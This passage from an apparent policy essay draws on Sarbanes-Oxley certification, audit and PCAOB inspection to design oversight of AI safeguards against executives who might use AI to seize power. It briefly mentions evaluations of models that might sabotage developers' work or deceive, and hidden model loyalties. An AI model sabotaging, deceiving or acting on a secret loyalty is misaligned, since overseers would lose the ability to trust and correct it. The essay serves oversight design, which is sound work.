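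The two offenses are hard to tell apart, since knowingly signing a false statement already seems willful. Salky and Rosman (2004) write in *Is Sarbanes-Oxley Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge?* that the government accepted it must also prove the officer knew his conduct was illegal to obtain the heavier penalty. They add that "fairly presents" requires more than compliance with accounting rules, so in theory an officer could commit the crime even if the accounts follow every rule.

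Section 906 does not mention internal controls. It penalizes a lie about them only indirectly, through its requirement that the whole report comply with the law. A statute for AI safeguards would have to penalize false statements about the safeguards directly.

Congress also left it unclear what happens to an officer who refuses to sign. Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) pointed out that section 906 on its face sets no penalty for failing to certify. In a letter that Biden put into the Senate record, the Justice Department said it could prosecute such officers under other criminal laws (*Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, 2003). An officer with doubts can also delay the report until it is accurate. In 2004, a delay exposed the company to a fine of only $100 a day, though investors would probably react badly.

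### The clawback and sub-certification

Under Section 304, if a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus, incentive pay or equity pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts first appeared. They must also give up any profits from selling the company's shares in that period.

The section does not specify whose misconduct counts. *The SEC Claws Back* (Law Offices of Daniel J. Hurson, 2009) describes it as "virtually ignored" until the SEC began to enforce it in earnest that year. In the test case, the SEC demanded repayment from a former chief executive of CSK Auto, a car-parts retailer, whom it did not accuse of taking part in the fraud. Schreiber, Karron and Puri call this policy aggressive in *Directors' and Officers' Liability Developments in 2009* (2010). A federal appeals court accepted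 the SEC's reading of the section in 2016. Under that reading, executives can lose their bonuses even if they deliberately avoid learning how their subordinates meet targets.

A clawback would be much weaker for AI safeguards than it is under Sarbanes-Oxley. An executive who wants control over a government is not motivated by a bonus, and AI has no equivalent of a financial restatement to trigger repayment.

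Many companies practice sub-certification, although the Act does not mention it. Before the two officers sign, division heads, controllers and other managers sign similar statements about their own areas, and some of them collect signatures from their staff. At WorldCom, sub-certification would have required people such as Buford Yates and David Myers to sign a false statement every quarter. It could also have made a refusal harder to ignore, because quietly replacing a named manager's signature is harder than finding another employee to make an accounting entry.

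Sub-certification can also protect a top executive, who can say that everyone below him signed. The SEC has not always accepted this defense. In an early case, it took action against a chief executive who had relied on the word of a 27-year-old executive vice president.

### How a signature could deter

Supporters expect certification to work in three ways. First, it makes it harder for a chief executive to claim that accounting was somebody else's job, because he has stated in writing that he is responsible for the controls and has evaluated them. Second, the certificate and the evaluations behind it give investigators a dated record of what he claimed to know. Third, having to sign gives him a reason to question his subordinates beforehand, and gives them a reason to tell him about problems before he signs.

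Critics reply that little of this was new. Executives who signed or approved false reports were already liable before 2002. Salky and Rosman note that anyone who knowingly and willfully filed a false periodic report faced up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Since those penalties did not deter Sullivan, critics might doubt that a second signature would be a deterrent.

The Act requires two named people to certify in the same words every quarter. It is plausibly harder, psychologically, to sign a specific false statement than to let a false report go out, and easier for a subordinate to say "you can't sign that" than to object to accounting in general. Both effects depend on executives believing that a false signature might have consequences.

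### HealthSouth

HealthSouth was a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Birmingham, Alabama. Its founder, Richard Scrushy, was the first chief executive charged under the Act, in a case involving a $2.7 billion overstatement of earnings, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*.

The evidence against Scrushy looked overwhelming. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, including all five of the company's former finance chiefs (Aaron Beam, Michael Martin, William Owens, Weston Smith and Malcolm McVay), who testified against him, PBS reported in *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. Owens and Smith had pleaded guilty to violating the certification provisions. Prosecutors also played secret recordings of Scrushy.

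The indictment of October 2003 contained three charges under section 906, all for the willful offense. Salky and Rosman summarize them:

- Scrushy certified a false report for the second quarter of 2002;
- he caused the company's chief executive at the time and its finance chief to certify a false report for the third quarter;
- in March 2003 he attempted to cause the finance chief to certify an amended version that was also false.

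In two of the three charges, someone else had signed the certificate. Section 906 requires certificates from the chief executive and the chief financial officer, and the person who runs a company may be neither. A founder with a majority of the votes at an AI developer could give up the title of chief executive and still control the company. A certification law for AI would have to cover anyone who can in practice order a safeguard removed.

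Testimony began in January 2005. According to the Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005), the jury restarted its deliberations on June 22 after an ill juror left. Six days later, it acquitted Scrushy of all 36 remaining charges.

Scrushy did not testify. According to American Medical News (2005), his lawyers said he was the unwitting scapegoat of subordinates who had inflated the share price to get rich, then turned on him to save themselves. The witnesses' guilty pleas made the case look strong, but they also gave each witness a motive to blame him. The trial also took place in a city where he was a generous philanthropist, the Lawrence Journal-World noted in *Former HealthSouth chief executive acquitted on all counts in fraud case*.

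Lawyers who spoke to the press did not blame the certification provision for Scrushy's acquittal. By the end it accounted for one of the 36 charges, and jurors had to work through a 37-page verdict form. In The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, the securities litigator Timothy Hoeffner explains that a jury which decided Scrushy knew of the fraud would naturally have convicted him of false certification too. This is fair to the statute, but it also shows how little the certificate added, since prosecutors still had to prove that Scrushy knew about the fraud and could not do so with his signature.

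He was still held liable in civil court, which requires less proof than criminal court. JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009) reports that he settled the SEC's fraud claims for $81 million in 2007 and lost a $2.88 billion civil suit two years later. His lawyers said he could not pay that amount. He also went to prison, but for bribery in a separate case involving a former governor of Alabama (Pressman, *HealthSouth scandal*, 2023).

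### How often the government has enforced certification

Prosecutors seem to have used section 906 rarely since then, although nobody appears to publish a full count. Madigan found in *SOX* that "just a handful" of cases for violating any part of the Act had reached court four years after it became law. *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley* (2012), a law firm's blog post based partly on a Wall Street Journal report, claims that the threat of prison for false certification had gone "totally unused" by the Act's tenth anniversary. That overlooks Owens and Smith, but such prosecutions were probably rare.

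The blog post also relays an explanation from David Cardona, who had recently left the FBI for the SEC. He said officials began to doubt that they could persuade juries in complex financial cases after a jury acquitted two hedge-fund managers at the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2009. Prosecutors still bring certification charges when the facts are blatant. One later indictment alleged that a certificate was forged and that the person named on it was not the acting finance chief.

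The civil record is better documented. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, studied more than two decades of SEC enforcement of section 302 and found that action against executives of S&P 500 companies was "nearly nonexistent". Their summary of the work, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), gives the numbers:

| SEC enforcement | Number |
|---|---|
| All actions, fiscal year 2023 | 784 |
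| All actions, fiscal year 2024 | 583 |
| Certification actions against chief executives and finance chiefs, 2020–2024 | Fewer than 24 |
| Cases ever brought for a negligent certification alone | 0 |
| Cases ever brought for a knowingly false certification alone | Apparently 1 |

Steinberg and Steinberg argue that section 302 covers negligence as well as deliberate lies, so the SEC could win cases over false certifications without proving what an executive knew. Instead, it usually adds a certification claim to a fraud claim, mostly against executives of small companies. Zito reviewed five years of cases in *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020) and similarly found that the SEC rarely pursues a false certification unless the case also involves fraud or a serious accounting irregularity.

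Certification cases are probably rare because enforcers rely mainly on fraud charges and because senior people are hard to pursue under any law. The low number doesn't prove that certification failed, since a perfect deterrent would also produce no cases. But if certification had deterred nearly everyone, the SEC would be expected to bring few fraud cases too, and it still brings them. Buell's *Limits of Individual Prosecutions* (2024) notes that the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing after the financial crisis at which its chair asked why so few senior people had been prosecuted, and that the committee returned to the accountability of corporate leaders more than thirteen years later, in December 2023.

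### Three objections and the replies to them

Signing the certificate soon becomes routine, because the wording barely changes from quarter to quarter and lawyers prepare it. A partial remedy is to make executives certify facts that change, such as a list of everyone who has bypassed a control since the last certificate. They would then have to read the list, or at least ask someone about it.

The HealthSouth trial showed how hard it is to prove that an executive knew a certificate was false. Prosecutors can get around this if the certificate concerns the executive's own acts. If he certifies, "I did not order anyone to disable the log," and prosecutors prove that he did, they have nearly proved that he lied, since he would know about the order unless he had forgotten it.

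The most troubling objection is that certification may lead executives to avoid information, since a chief executive who never asks about problems can sign with a clear conscience. The drafters of section 302 partly anticipated this by requiring officers to certify that they have designed the controls to bring material information to them. An executive who arranges to hear nothing therefore signs a false certification. Criminal courts can also treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, as the judge told the jury at Bernard Ebbers's trial. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* argues that reckless certification should also be a crime. That would make ignorance less attractive, though it might also drive cautious people away from the job.

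### Whether certification by itself improved reporting

Researchers have struggled to isolate the effect of certification because it was introduced alongside new audit committee rules, a new auditing regulator and heavier criminal sentences. Cunningham (2025), in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, told a House subcommittee that strong audit committees and officer certification appear to work better than audits of controls, because the wrongdoers are usually officers, not auditors. He cites research by Bajra and colleagues, who found that compliance with section 302, but not section 404, was associated with better financial statements.

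This is the most direct evidence for premise 2, and it is encouraging. But better-run companies may comply better with section 302, in which case the certificate did not cause the improvement. Cunningham also argued in his testimony for exempting more companies from section 404(b), so he had reason to favor the comparison. Better reporting across many companies also does not show that certification restrains the rare executive who intends to deceive.

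### A specimen certificate for AI safeguards

Executives can also be required to certify things other than financial accounts. Intelligize's *Department of Justice Gets Touchy Over Corporate Enforcement Record* describes criminal settlements that require chief executives and chief compliance officers to certify that their compliance programs are effective. Under the SEC's market access rule, chief executives of some brokers certify their trading controls every year.

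The table contains a hypothetical certificate for the chief executive of a frontier developer to sign each quarter. It covers the whole quarter, unlike the section 404 assessment, which covers controls as of the end of the fiscal year. A guardrail-free model is a version without refusal safeguards.

| Sentence | Could an honest executive sign it? |
|---|---|
| 1. I am responsible for the approval, logging and refusal safeguards on the models listed in the annex. | Yes |
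| 2. This quarter I did not bypass or weaken a safeguard, or ask anyone else to, except as the annex states. | Yes, because it concerns his own conduct |
| 3. I have told the auditor and the board of every bypass by a senior manager that I know of, however small. | Yes |
| 4. The annex names every guardrail-free model that I know we hold, and everyone with access to it. | Yes, if he has made a serious inquiry |
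| 5. Nobody copied a listed model or changed its training code without two approvals. | Only "to my knowledge", since he relies on what the systems recorded |
| 6. The logs are complete. | No, but he could state that outside testers tried to use the models without leaving a record, and failed |
| 7. The models refuse every prohibited request, whoever makes it. | No, but he could report how often they refused in specified tests |
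| 8. No model has a secret loyalty to anyone. | No, because there is no accepted test that could establish it |

An executive can sign the first four sentences as confidently as he signs the accounts, because they are about people. The last three are about how complex systems behave, and a law that required executives to sign them would force honest ones to refuse or lie. Fortunately, sentences 2 to 4 bear most directly on an executive who wants to remove a safeguard quietly, though they do not cover a safeguard that fails without anyone causing the failure.

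### When the threat of punishment deters

Suppose an executive is deciding whether to use his company's AI to seize power. Let *s* be his chance of success, *G* what he gains if he succeeds, *q* the chance he is punished if the courts can still reach him, and *L* what he loses if he is punished. *G* and *L* are in the same arbitrary units, and he cares only about the average outcome.

If he remains liable even after succeeding, as an accounting fraudster usually does, his expected punishment is *qL* and his expected gain is *sG*. The threat of punishment deters him when *qL > sG*. If success puts him beyond prosecution, he risks punishment only when he fails, which happens with probability 1 − *s*. The threat then deters him only when *(1 − s)qL > sG*.

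The numbers below are invented to illustrate the difference.

| Case | *s* | *q* | *L* | Largest gain deterred if liability survives success | Largest gain deterred if success ends liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Punishment is certain within the courts' reach | 0.8 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Success is unlikely | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 | 50 | 40 |

In the baseline case, if an offender who succeeds cannot be punished, the largest gain that the threat of punishment can deter falls from 12.5 to 2.5. Either making punishment certain after a failed attempt or doubling the sentence raises it only to 5, while reducing the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2 raises it to 40. A legislature would therefore deter this kind of offender much more effectively with safeguards that make the attempt likely to fail than with longer prison terms for false certificates.

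Certification could still help stop the attempt. An executive who needs a year to prepare would have to sign about four false certificates while the courts can still punish him. Each could expose him before he succeeds, but only if someone outside his control checks what he signed.

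## Attestation by outside auditors, and who supervises them

Section 404 of the Act requires this outside check for financial accounts. Managers assess the controls under section 404(a), and an outside audit firm gives its own opinion on them under section 404(b).

The Act requires the auditor to attest to management's assessment, but in practice the auditor judges the controls directly. Under AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard for these audits, the auditor uses the same framework as management (usually COSO's) but gathers separate evidence. Management must confirm in writing that it did not base its conclusion on the auditor's work. If the auditor finds a material weakness that management left out, the auditor must describe it in the audit report and state that management omitted it.

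Writers on AI safety often use "audit" for several activities that accountants keep apart:

| Activity | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Management | A conclusion on whether the company's controls were effective |
| Certification | The chief executive and chief financial officer | Signed statements for which they are personally liable |
| Attestation | An independent audit firm | An opinion on the controls, measured against stated criteria |
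| Evaluation | An AI developer, or an outside group such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | A measurement of what a model can do or will refuse to do |
| Inspection | The PCAOB | Findings on how well an audit firm did its audits |

An attestation would have to cover whether the company has a process that keeps its model refusing dangerous requests, even when its chief executive wants the refusals removed. An evaluation showing that the model refused 98 of 100 such requests in March would not be enough.

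### One control audit from start to finish

Consider an invented manufacturer whose financial year ends on December 31. Its auditor has decided that a misstatement of $4 million would be material.

Under AS 2201, the auditor works from the top down, starting with the accounts as a whole and identifying where a material misstatement could plausibly arise, such as in payments to suppliers. The accounts of those payments are accurate only if, among other things, the bills are real, complete and correctly valued, so the auditor considers how each of these conditions could fail. For example, a clerk could invent a supplier and pay it.

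The auditor then looks at entity-level controls. A strong audit committee and a competent internal audit department may let the auditor test individual processes less, while weak ones call for more testing. To understand the payment process, the auditor usually does a walkthrough, which means following one payment from the order to the ledger, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning employees along the way.

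The auditor tests only the controls that matter to the risk. The manufacturer has two such controls: a second employee must approve each new supplier, and the finance manager reviews all payments above $50,000 every month.

A test of design checks whether a control would work if competent people with the right authority operated it as written. Approval by the clerk's own subordinate would probably fail this test. A test of operation checks whether people do what the procedure says. AS 2201 ranks the evidence for this from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking is never enough by itself, so the auditor picks 25 new suppliers, looks for the approvals, and finds six missing.

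Next the auditor grades the deficiency. The grade depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large it could be. The company argues that the finance manager's monthly review makes up for the missing approvals. But a dishonest clerk could make 82 payments of $49,000 in a year, taking just over $4 million without a single payment reaching the manager. The review is not precise enough to compensate, and the auditor concludes that the company has a material weakness. (A less serious problem that still deserves attention is a "significant deficiency", which the auditor reports to the audit committee in writing.)

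A single material weakness requires the auditor to issue an adverse opinion, stating that the company's controls were not effective, even if hundreds of other controls worked. The company's accounts may still be accurate and receive a clean opinion. AS 2201 lists signs of a material weakness, including fraud by senior management in any amount and ineffective oversight by the audit committee. If management restricts what the auditor may examine, the auditor cannot give an opinion and must either say so or withdraw.

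This all-or-nothing rule would suit AI safeguards, since one unlogged route to a model without guardrails can make the other controls pointless. It would suit them less well that the opinion covers controls only as of a single date. If the manufacturer repaired its approvals in September, the auditor could test the new procedure, decide that it had run for long enough, and give a clean opinion as of December 31 without testing the old one. AS 2201 is stricter about the audit of the accounts, where an auditor who wants to rely on a control needs evidence that it worked throughout the period of reliance. An AI law should copy the stricter rule, because repairing a control in September does not undo the copying of a model in March. Security auditors already test controls over a period of months for one type of SOC 2 report, a common report on information security.

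### Why anyone should believe the auditor

Auditors have given clean opinions on controls at many companies that later had to correct their accounts. Their opinions are still more credible than management's own because rules give auditors some independence from management and someone else checks the auditors' work.

In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Section 201 of the Act now bars audit firms from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, financial software design, valuations, internal audit and several other services. The lead partner must rotate off the audit after five years. A firm also may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. The audit committee, rather than the finance chief, hires the firm and sets its fee, which the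 company still pays.

The PCAOB annually inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors review the working papers from some of each firm's audits. The PCAOB publishes the flaws found in individual audits, but it keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. It can also fine firms, bar individuals and cancel a firm's registration, which stops the firm from auditing public companies.

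There is fairly good evidence that inspections change how auditors behave. Because some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that were open to inspection with those that were not. Auditors open to inspection reported more material weaknesses and more often warned that a client might not survive. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that when inspectors faulted more of the auditors' work on controls, the auditors responded by issuing more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were misstated at the time. The second result is more persuasive because it suggests that auditors were catching real problems and not just protecting themselves.

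Audit firms act as if inspections matter. Former PCAOB employees helped KPMG staff obtain confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and the staff improved the files before inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An AI developer that knew which logs an inspector planned to sample would be tempted to improve them first, so an AI inspectorate would have to keep its plans confidential.

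### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The provision failed in the Senate, where the parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The board "remains in limbo", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025).

Its budget has shrunk since. The 2025 budget was $399.7 million, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025). The SEC (2026) approved $362.1 million for 2026, with pay cuts of 52 percent for the chair and 42 percent for the other members. Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the board has proposed $350 million for 2027, which also needs the SEC's approval. That would be about 12 percent less than in 2025.

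Most of the PCAOB's leadership is new. In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis chair of the five-person board and appointed three other members (SEC, 2026). Logothetis spent forty years at EY, one of the firms the board inspects. The chief auditor was due to leave in July after 17 years (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB chief auditor Barbara Vanich to depart*). In August the board was planning to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also delayed a new standard on audit firms' quality control, and Logothetis told staff to prepare a request for comments, expected to include the question of which of the standard's requirements are unnecessary (Mondaq, 2026, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities*).

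The SEC may take over some of the PCAOB's work without a new law. In March it advertised for managers of a "SOX Group" to investigate auditors, which National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) interprets as a possible sign that enforcement is moving to the SEC. This need not weaken enforcement, because the PCAOB must keep its cases secret until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant complained that this secrecy leads audit firms to drag them out.

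It is too early to know whether a smaller PCAOB can still do good inspections, but the episode shows how exposed a supervisor can be when another agency appoints its members and approves its budget. The PCAOB's new five-year plan would also be a poor model for AI in one respect. Umesh reports that the board will direct enforcement toward misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, but an AI supervisor would need to act on a disabled safeguard before it caused damage.

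### What an AI auditor would need

AI auditors lack the settled criteria that financial auditors have in accounting principles and COSO's framework. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a newsletter article, states that no standards exist for auditing the safety and security of AI. It reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, is leading a new nonprofit, Averi, which intends to help set such standards but will not perform audits itself. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) adds that some of Averi's funding comes from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

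Without common criteria, two firms can sell very different work under the same name. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, acknowledges this in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. Some providers attack a system to see where it breaks, some bring in doctors or hiring managers to judge it, and others sell software that lets companies test themselves. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives Fathom's own preference, comparing verification to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a developer kept its word. Crash tests are useful for customers, but they would miss the threat from senior insiders. A released model could pass every test while the chief executive privately used a version without guardrails that no tester had seen.

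Some safeguards would be easier to audit than others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Multi-party authorization and logging belong to the surrounding systems. Ordinary IT auditors already know how to test access controls and logs, and their findings stay valid fairly long because these systems change slowly. A statute could give these auditors a clear criterion, such as "no one person can copy a listed model".

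Refusal safeguards are part of the model. Any test of them has statistical limits, and the findings also go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around the safeguards. Governance is the cheapest to audit but also the easiest to fake. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit bureau, which had documented risk registers and procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not patched a known vulnerability.

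Competent auditors are also scarce. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, finds that few people have expertise in both AI and internal audit, and outside firms would presumably recruit from the same small group. An AI supervisor would have to help create a profession, whereas the PCAOB took charge of one that had licensed its members for about a century. Partnership on AI recommends that bodies overseeing AI auditors test their competence regularly, keep public registers, handle complaints and publish disciplinary outcomes.

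The third shortage is access. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions, without inspecting the most sensitive evidence. Under AS 2201, much of this would count as inquiry, the weakest kind of evidence. METR regards itself as a research organization, not an auditor, but its review shows how far current practice is from attestation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, came somewhat closer when OpenAI gave it limited, temporary access to the internal reasoning of two models.

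Developers have good reason to be careful, because someone who can read a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be able to leak them. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiers of access, monitored sessions and secure rooms. An auditor can test approvals and logs without seeing the weights, by examining how the company has configured its servers and trying to copy a dummy file without permission. The law could adopt the rule on restricted audits, so that a developer that denied access would get no audit opinion.

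### Who should choose and pay the auditor

In a popular group of proposals, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private "independent verification organizations" to certify that developers meet them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain such organizations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has created a pilot program for up to five of these organizations. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically select and pay the organization that certifies them.

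Supporters expect competition among verifiers to raise standards. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a marketplace of expert-led organizations that developers would opt into to gain a trusted signal and greater legal clarity. But competition improves a service only in the ways that customers want. A developer that mainly wants a certificate will prefer a lenient verifier, unless buyers or regulators can tell lenient verifiers from strict ones. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports licensed verifiers partly because public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. Public companies do, however, pay the firms that audit them.

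The Act left this conflict of interest in accounting but added checks on it, including the audit committee, the ban on consulting and the inspections. Licensed verifiers could therefore work despite the conflict, provided that someone inspects them and can revoke their licenses. The audit committee is the least promising check to copy, because a founder who chooses the directors indirectly chooses the auditor too.

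AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a developer's safety loses its own money, so it has a reason to be strict. This seems to be an improvement for accidents with identifiable victims, but it would do much less to prevent a seizure of power. The losses could exceed anything an insurer could pay, and the victims might have no working court in which to sue. Because an insurer can lose no more than its capital, it would have little reason to spend heavily on preventing the worst outcomes.

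A simpler remedy is for the supervisor to assign the auditor and pay it from a compulsory levy, so that no developer could take its business to a more lenient firm. The PCAOB already raises most of its budget through such a levy. According to the SEC, its fee for 2026 is $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers the rest. A newly assigned auditor would need time to learn how a developer works, and the supervisor might choose badly.

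### A supervised industry body

The supervisor could also examine developers with its own staff instead of using hired auditors. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers under the SEC's supervision. Google and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, have called for something similar for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly helped develop a proposal. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), an article in Lawfare, works out how such a body might operate.

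Membership would be compulsory for US developers with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that Thomas says only a handful of models exceed. The body's enforcement staff would audit each developer's practices from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Models used only internally would also have to pass safety tests, which is important here because developers rarely release models that lack guardrails. A government supervisor would approve the rules and hear appeals, and could step in if the body failed to act.

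Thomas wants most board members to be independent of the industry, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the board, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its money. He also proposes a statutory minimum for the charge, set as a share of spending on computing, and a rule that only the board may remove its members. Both would protect the board from the kind of pressure the SEC has put on the PCAOB.

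That protection is especially useful against coups. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among those who might misuse AI to seize power, so an auditor who answers only to the president's appointees would be a weak check on a developer working with the president. A private board with fixed terms would be harder to replace, though the supervisor could still veto candidates and would have to approve the budget.

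The main worry is capture by the industry. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single broker matters much to it. A body with five or ten members would depend on them for information, and its staff might hope to work for them later. Thomas replies that rivals want each other scrutinized, and he would pay engineers about $1 million a year to attract and keep them. The first point is plausible when a rule hurts one company more than another, but less convincing when a rule constrains every chief executive, since they would all have the same reason to want it weakened.

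Thomas also concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages. He favors an industry body because Congress has repeatedly created such bodies and has never given an ordinary agency all of these powers. The full version of either would need legislation.

### What internal audit can add

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued in 2023 that frontier AI developers should have an internal audit team, which is there all year, whereas an outside auditor only visits. The team checks the company's risk management and reports to the board instead of to senior managers. Directors work part-time and mostly hear what executives choose to tell them, so they need someone to assess how far they can trust what they are told. The team could also receive complaints from employees who fear retaliation, while keeping sensitive technical information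 inside the company.

Schuett admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. At WorldCom, for instance, the internal auditors reported mostly to the finance chief behind the fraud. Schuett regards outside auditors as an important complement to internal ones.

Gomez and colleagues examine how a developer could set up an internal audit team, and they favor a permanent head who brings in outside specialists when necessary. Employees can inspect the most sensitive material within the company's security, and the outsiders make the findings more credible. AS 2201 similarly lets an outside auditor share the work with employees, but the auditor must do more of it as the risk associated with a control rises. The auditor would therefore have to do most of the work on safeguards against the chief executive.

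Internal audit's greatest practical advantage may be speed. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three. They suggest continuous auditing, in which software constantly checks controls, for systems such as logs. An alert on the day someone disabled a log would be far more useful than an adverse opinion the following spring, as long as it also reached someone outside the company.

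Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risks, but the code lets them choose who provides it. If a company's founder controls the board, an internal auditor who reports to the directors in effect reports to the founder. A law could require the head of internal audit to send serious findings to the supervisor as well, and bar the company from dismissing that person without the supervisor's consent.

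## Whether the mandates reduced fraud

Premise 4 in the argument for copying the Act is that its mandates reduced fraud at a bearable cost. Researchers have written a great deal about the first half of this premise, but much of their work supports a weaker claim than the argument needs. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- Companies with weak controls have more fraud.
- Reports on controls warn investors of fraud before it comes to light.
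- Because of the Act, there is less fraud than there would otherwise have been.

The evidence is fairly good that weak controls are linked to fraud, mixed on whether control reports help predict it, and thin on whether the Act reduced it. Companies had good and bad controls long before 2002, so the link could exist even if the Act changed nothing. Control reports could also help predict fraud without preventing any.

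### Weak controls and later fraud

Around the time of the Act, experts disagreed about whether controls do much to stop fraud by top managers. In 2000 a panel on the effectiveness of audits declined to recommend that auditors test controls, because it was unclear that strong controls would reduce such fraud. Harvey Goldschmid, an SEC commissioner, said in 2003 that strong controls "significantly deter management from committing fraud". In 2006 Thomas Golden, a forensic accounting specialist at PwC, said it was wrong to expect the Act's controls to make fraud less likely, because nearly all large frauds involve collusion.

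Neither side had much data. Earlier studies had linked weak controls to less reliable accounts, but one attributed the link to honest errors. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2017) looked specifically at fraud.

The study covered 14,093 auditors' opinions on internal controls, for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. Auditors reported at least one material weakness in 1,488 of them, about 11 percent. The study used settled shareholder lawsuits and enforcement actions by the SEC and the Justice Department to identify companies where an alleged accounting fraud came to light between 2005 and 2010. There were 127 cases, and 115 of them named the chief executive or the chief financial officer.

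An auditor who has just learned of a fraud will naturally report weak controls too, but that link would not help predict fraud. Donelson and colleagues therefore counted only frauds revealed at least a week after the auditor's opinion and within three years of it. The average gap was 526 days, so most of the auditors probably did not know about the fraud when they gave their opinions.

The researchers paired each adverse opinion with a clean opinion from the same year, at a company that looked about equally likely to have a material weakness given its size, complexity, growth and financial health. This gave 1,406 close pairs. Fraud later came to light at 2.49 percent of the companies with a material weakness, about 2.7 times the rate of 0.92 percent at the matched companies. These rates rest on only 35 and 13 cases, respectively. A regression on the full sample gave a similar result, with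 a material weakness raising the chance of a later fraud case by 1.24 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.60 percent.

### Why weak controls might lead to fraud

Donelson and colleagues tested three explanations for this link. Each predicts a different pattern of fraud.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| A weak control over one account lets managers falsify that account | Fraud in the same area as the weakness | Only 5 of 27 frauds already under way at the time of an adverse opinion were in an area with a reported weakness |
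| Weak entity-level controls let managers falsify any account | Fraud at companies with entity-level weaknesses, anywhere in the accounts | Entity-level weaknesses predicted fraud, and weaknesses confined to particular processes did not |
| Bad managers both tolerate weak controls and commit fraud | Weaknesses also predict frauds that start later, and deception that doesn't involve the accounts | Weaknesses predicted neither |

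Researchers have concluded that weak entity-level controls give top managers a general opportunity to commit fraud. Their work is the best evidence that strong entity-level controls make management override harder.

Entity-level controls are a broad category, however, and the most common weakness among them was a shortage of competent accounting staff. Auditors reported an inadequate audit committee only 17 times and an inadequate internal audit function only 33 times. *Sarbanes-Oxley Is a Warning System for Fraud*, an article by Brooks from the business school where two of the researchers worked, gives the lack of an independent internal auditor as an example of the bad practices behind most of the frauds, but the study has too few such cases to show that. When the researchers tested each type of entity-level weakness separately, they detected a link with fraud for only two: poor control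 over subsidiaries and related parties, and ethical or compliance problems among staff.

The result is also only an association, because nobody assigned weak controls to companies at random. An adverse opinion might make lawyers and regulators look harder, so that they find more fraud even if there isn't more of it. Among other checks, the researchers read the first legal complaint in each of the 36 cases that followed an adverse opinion, and only three mentioned the weakness. They also used a score that other accountants had developed from warning signs in published accounts, such as unusual sales growth. The score averaged 1.41 at companies with material weaknesses and 0.60 at the matched companies, which suggests that there was more fraud at the companies with weak controls.

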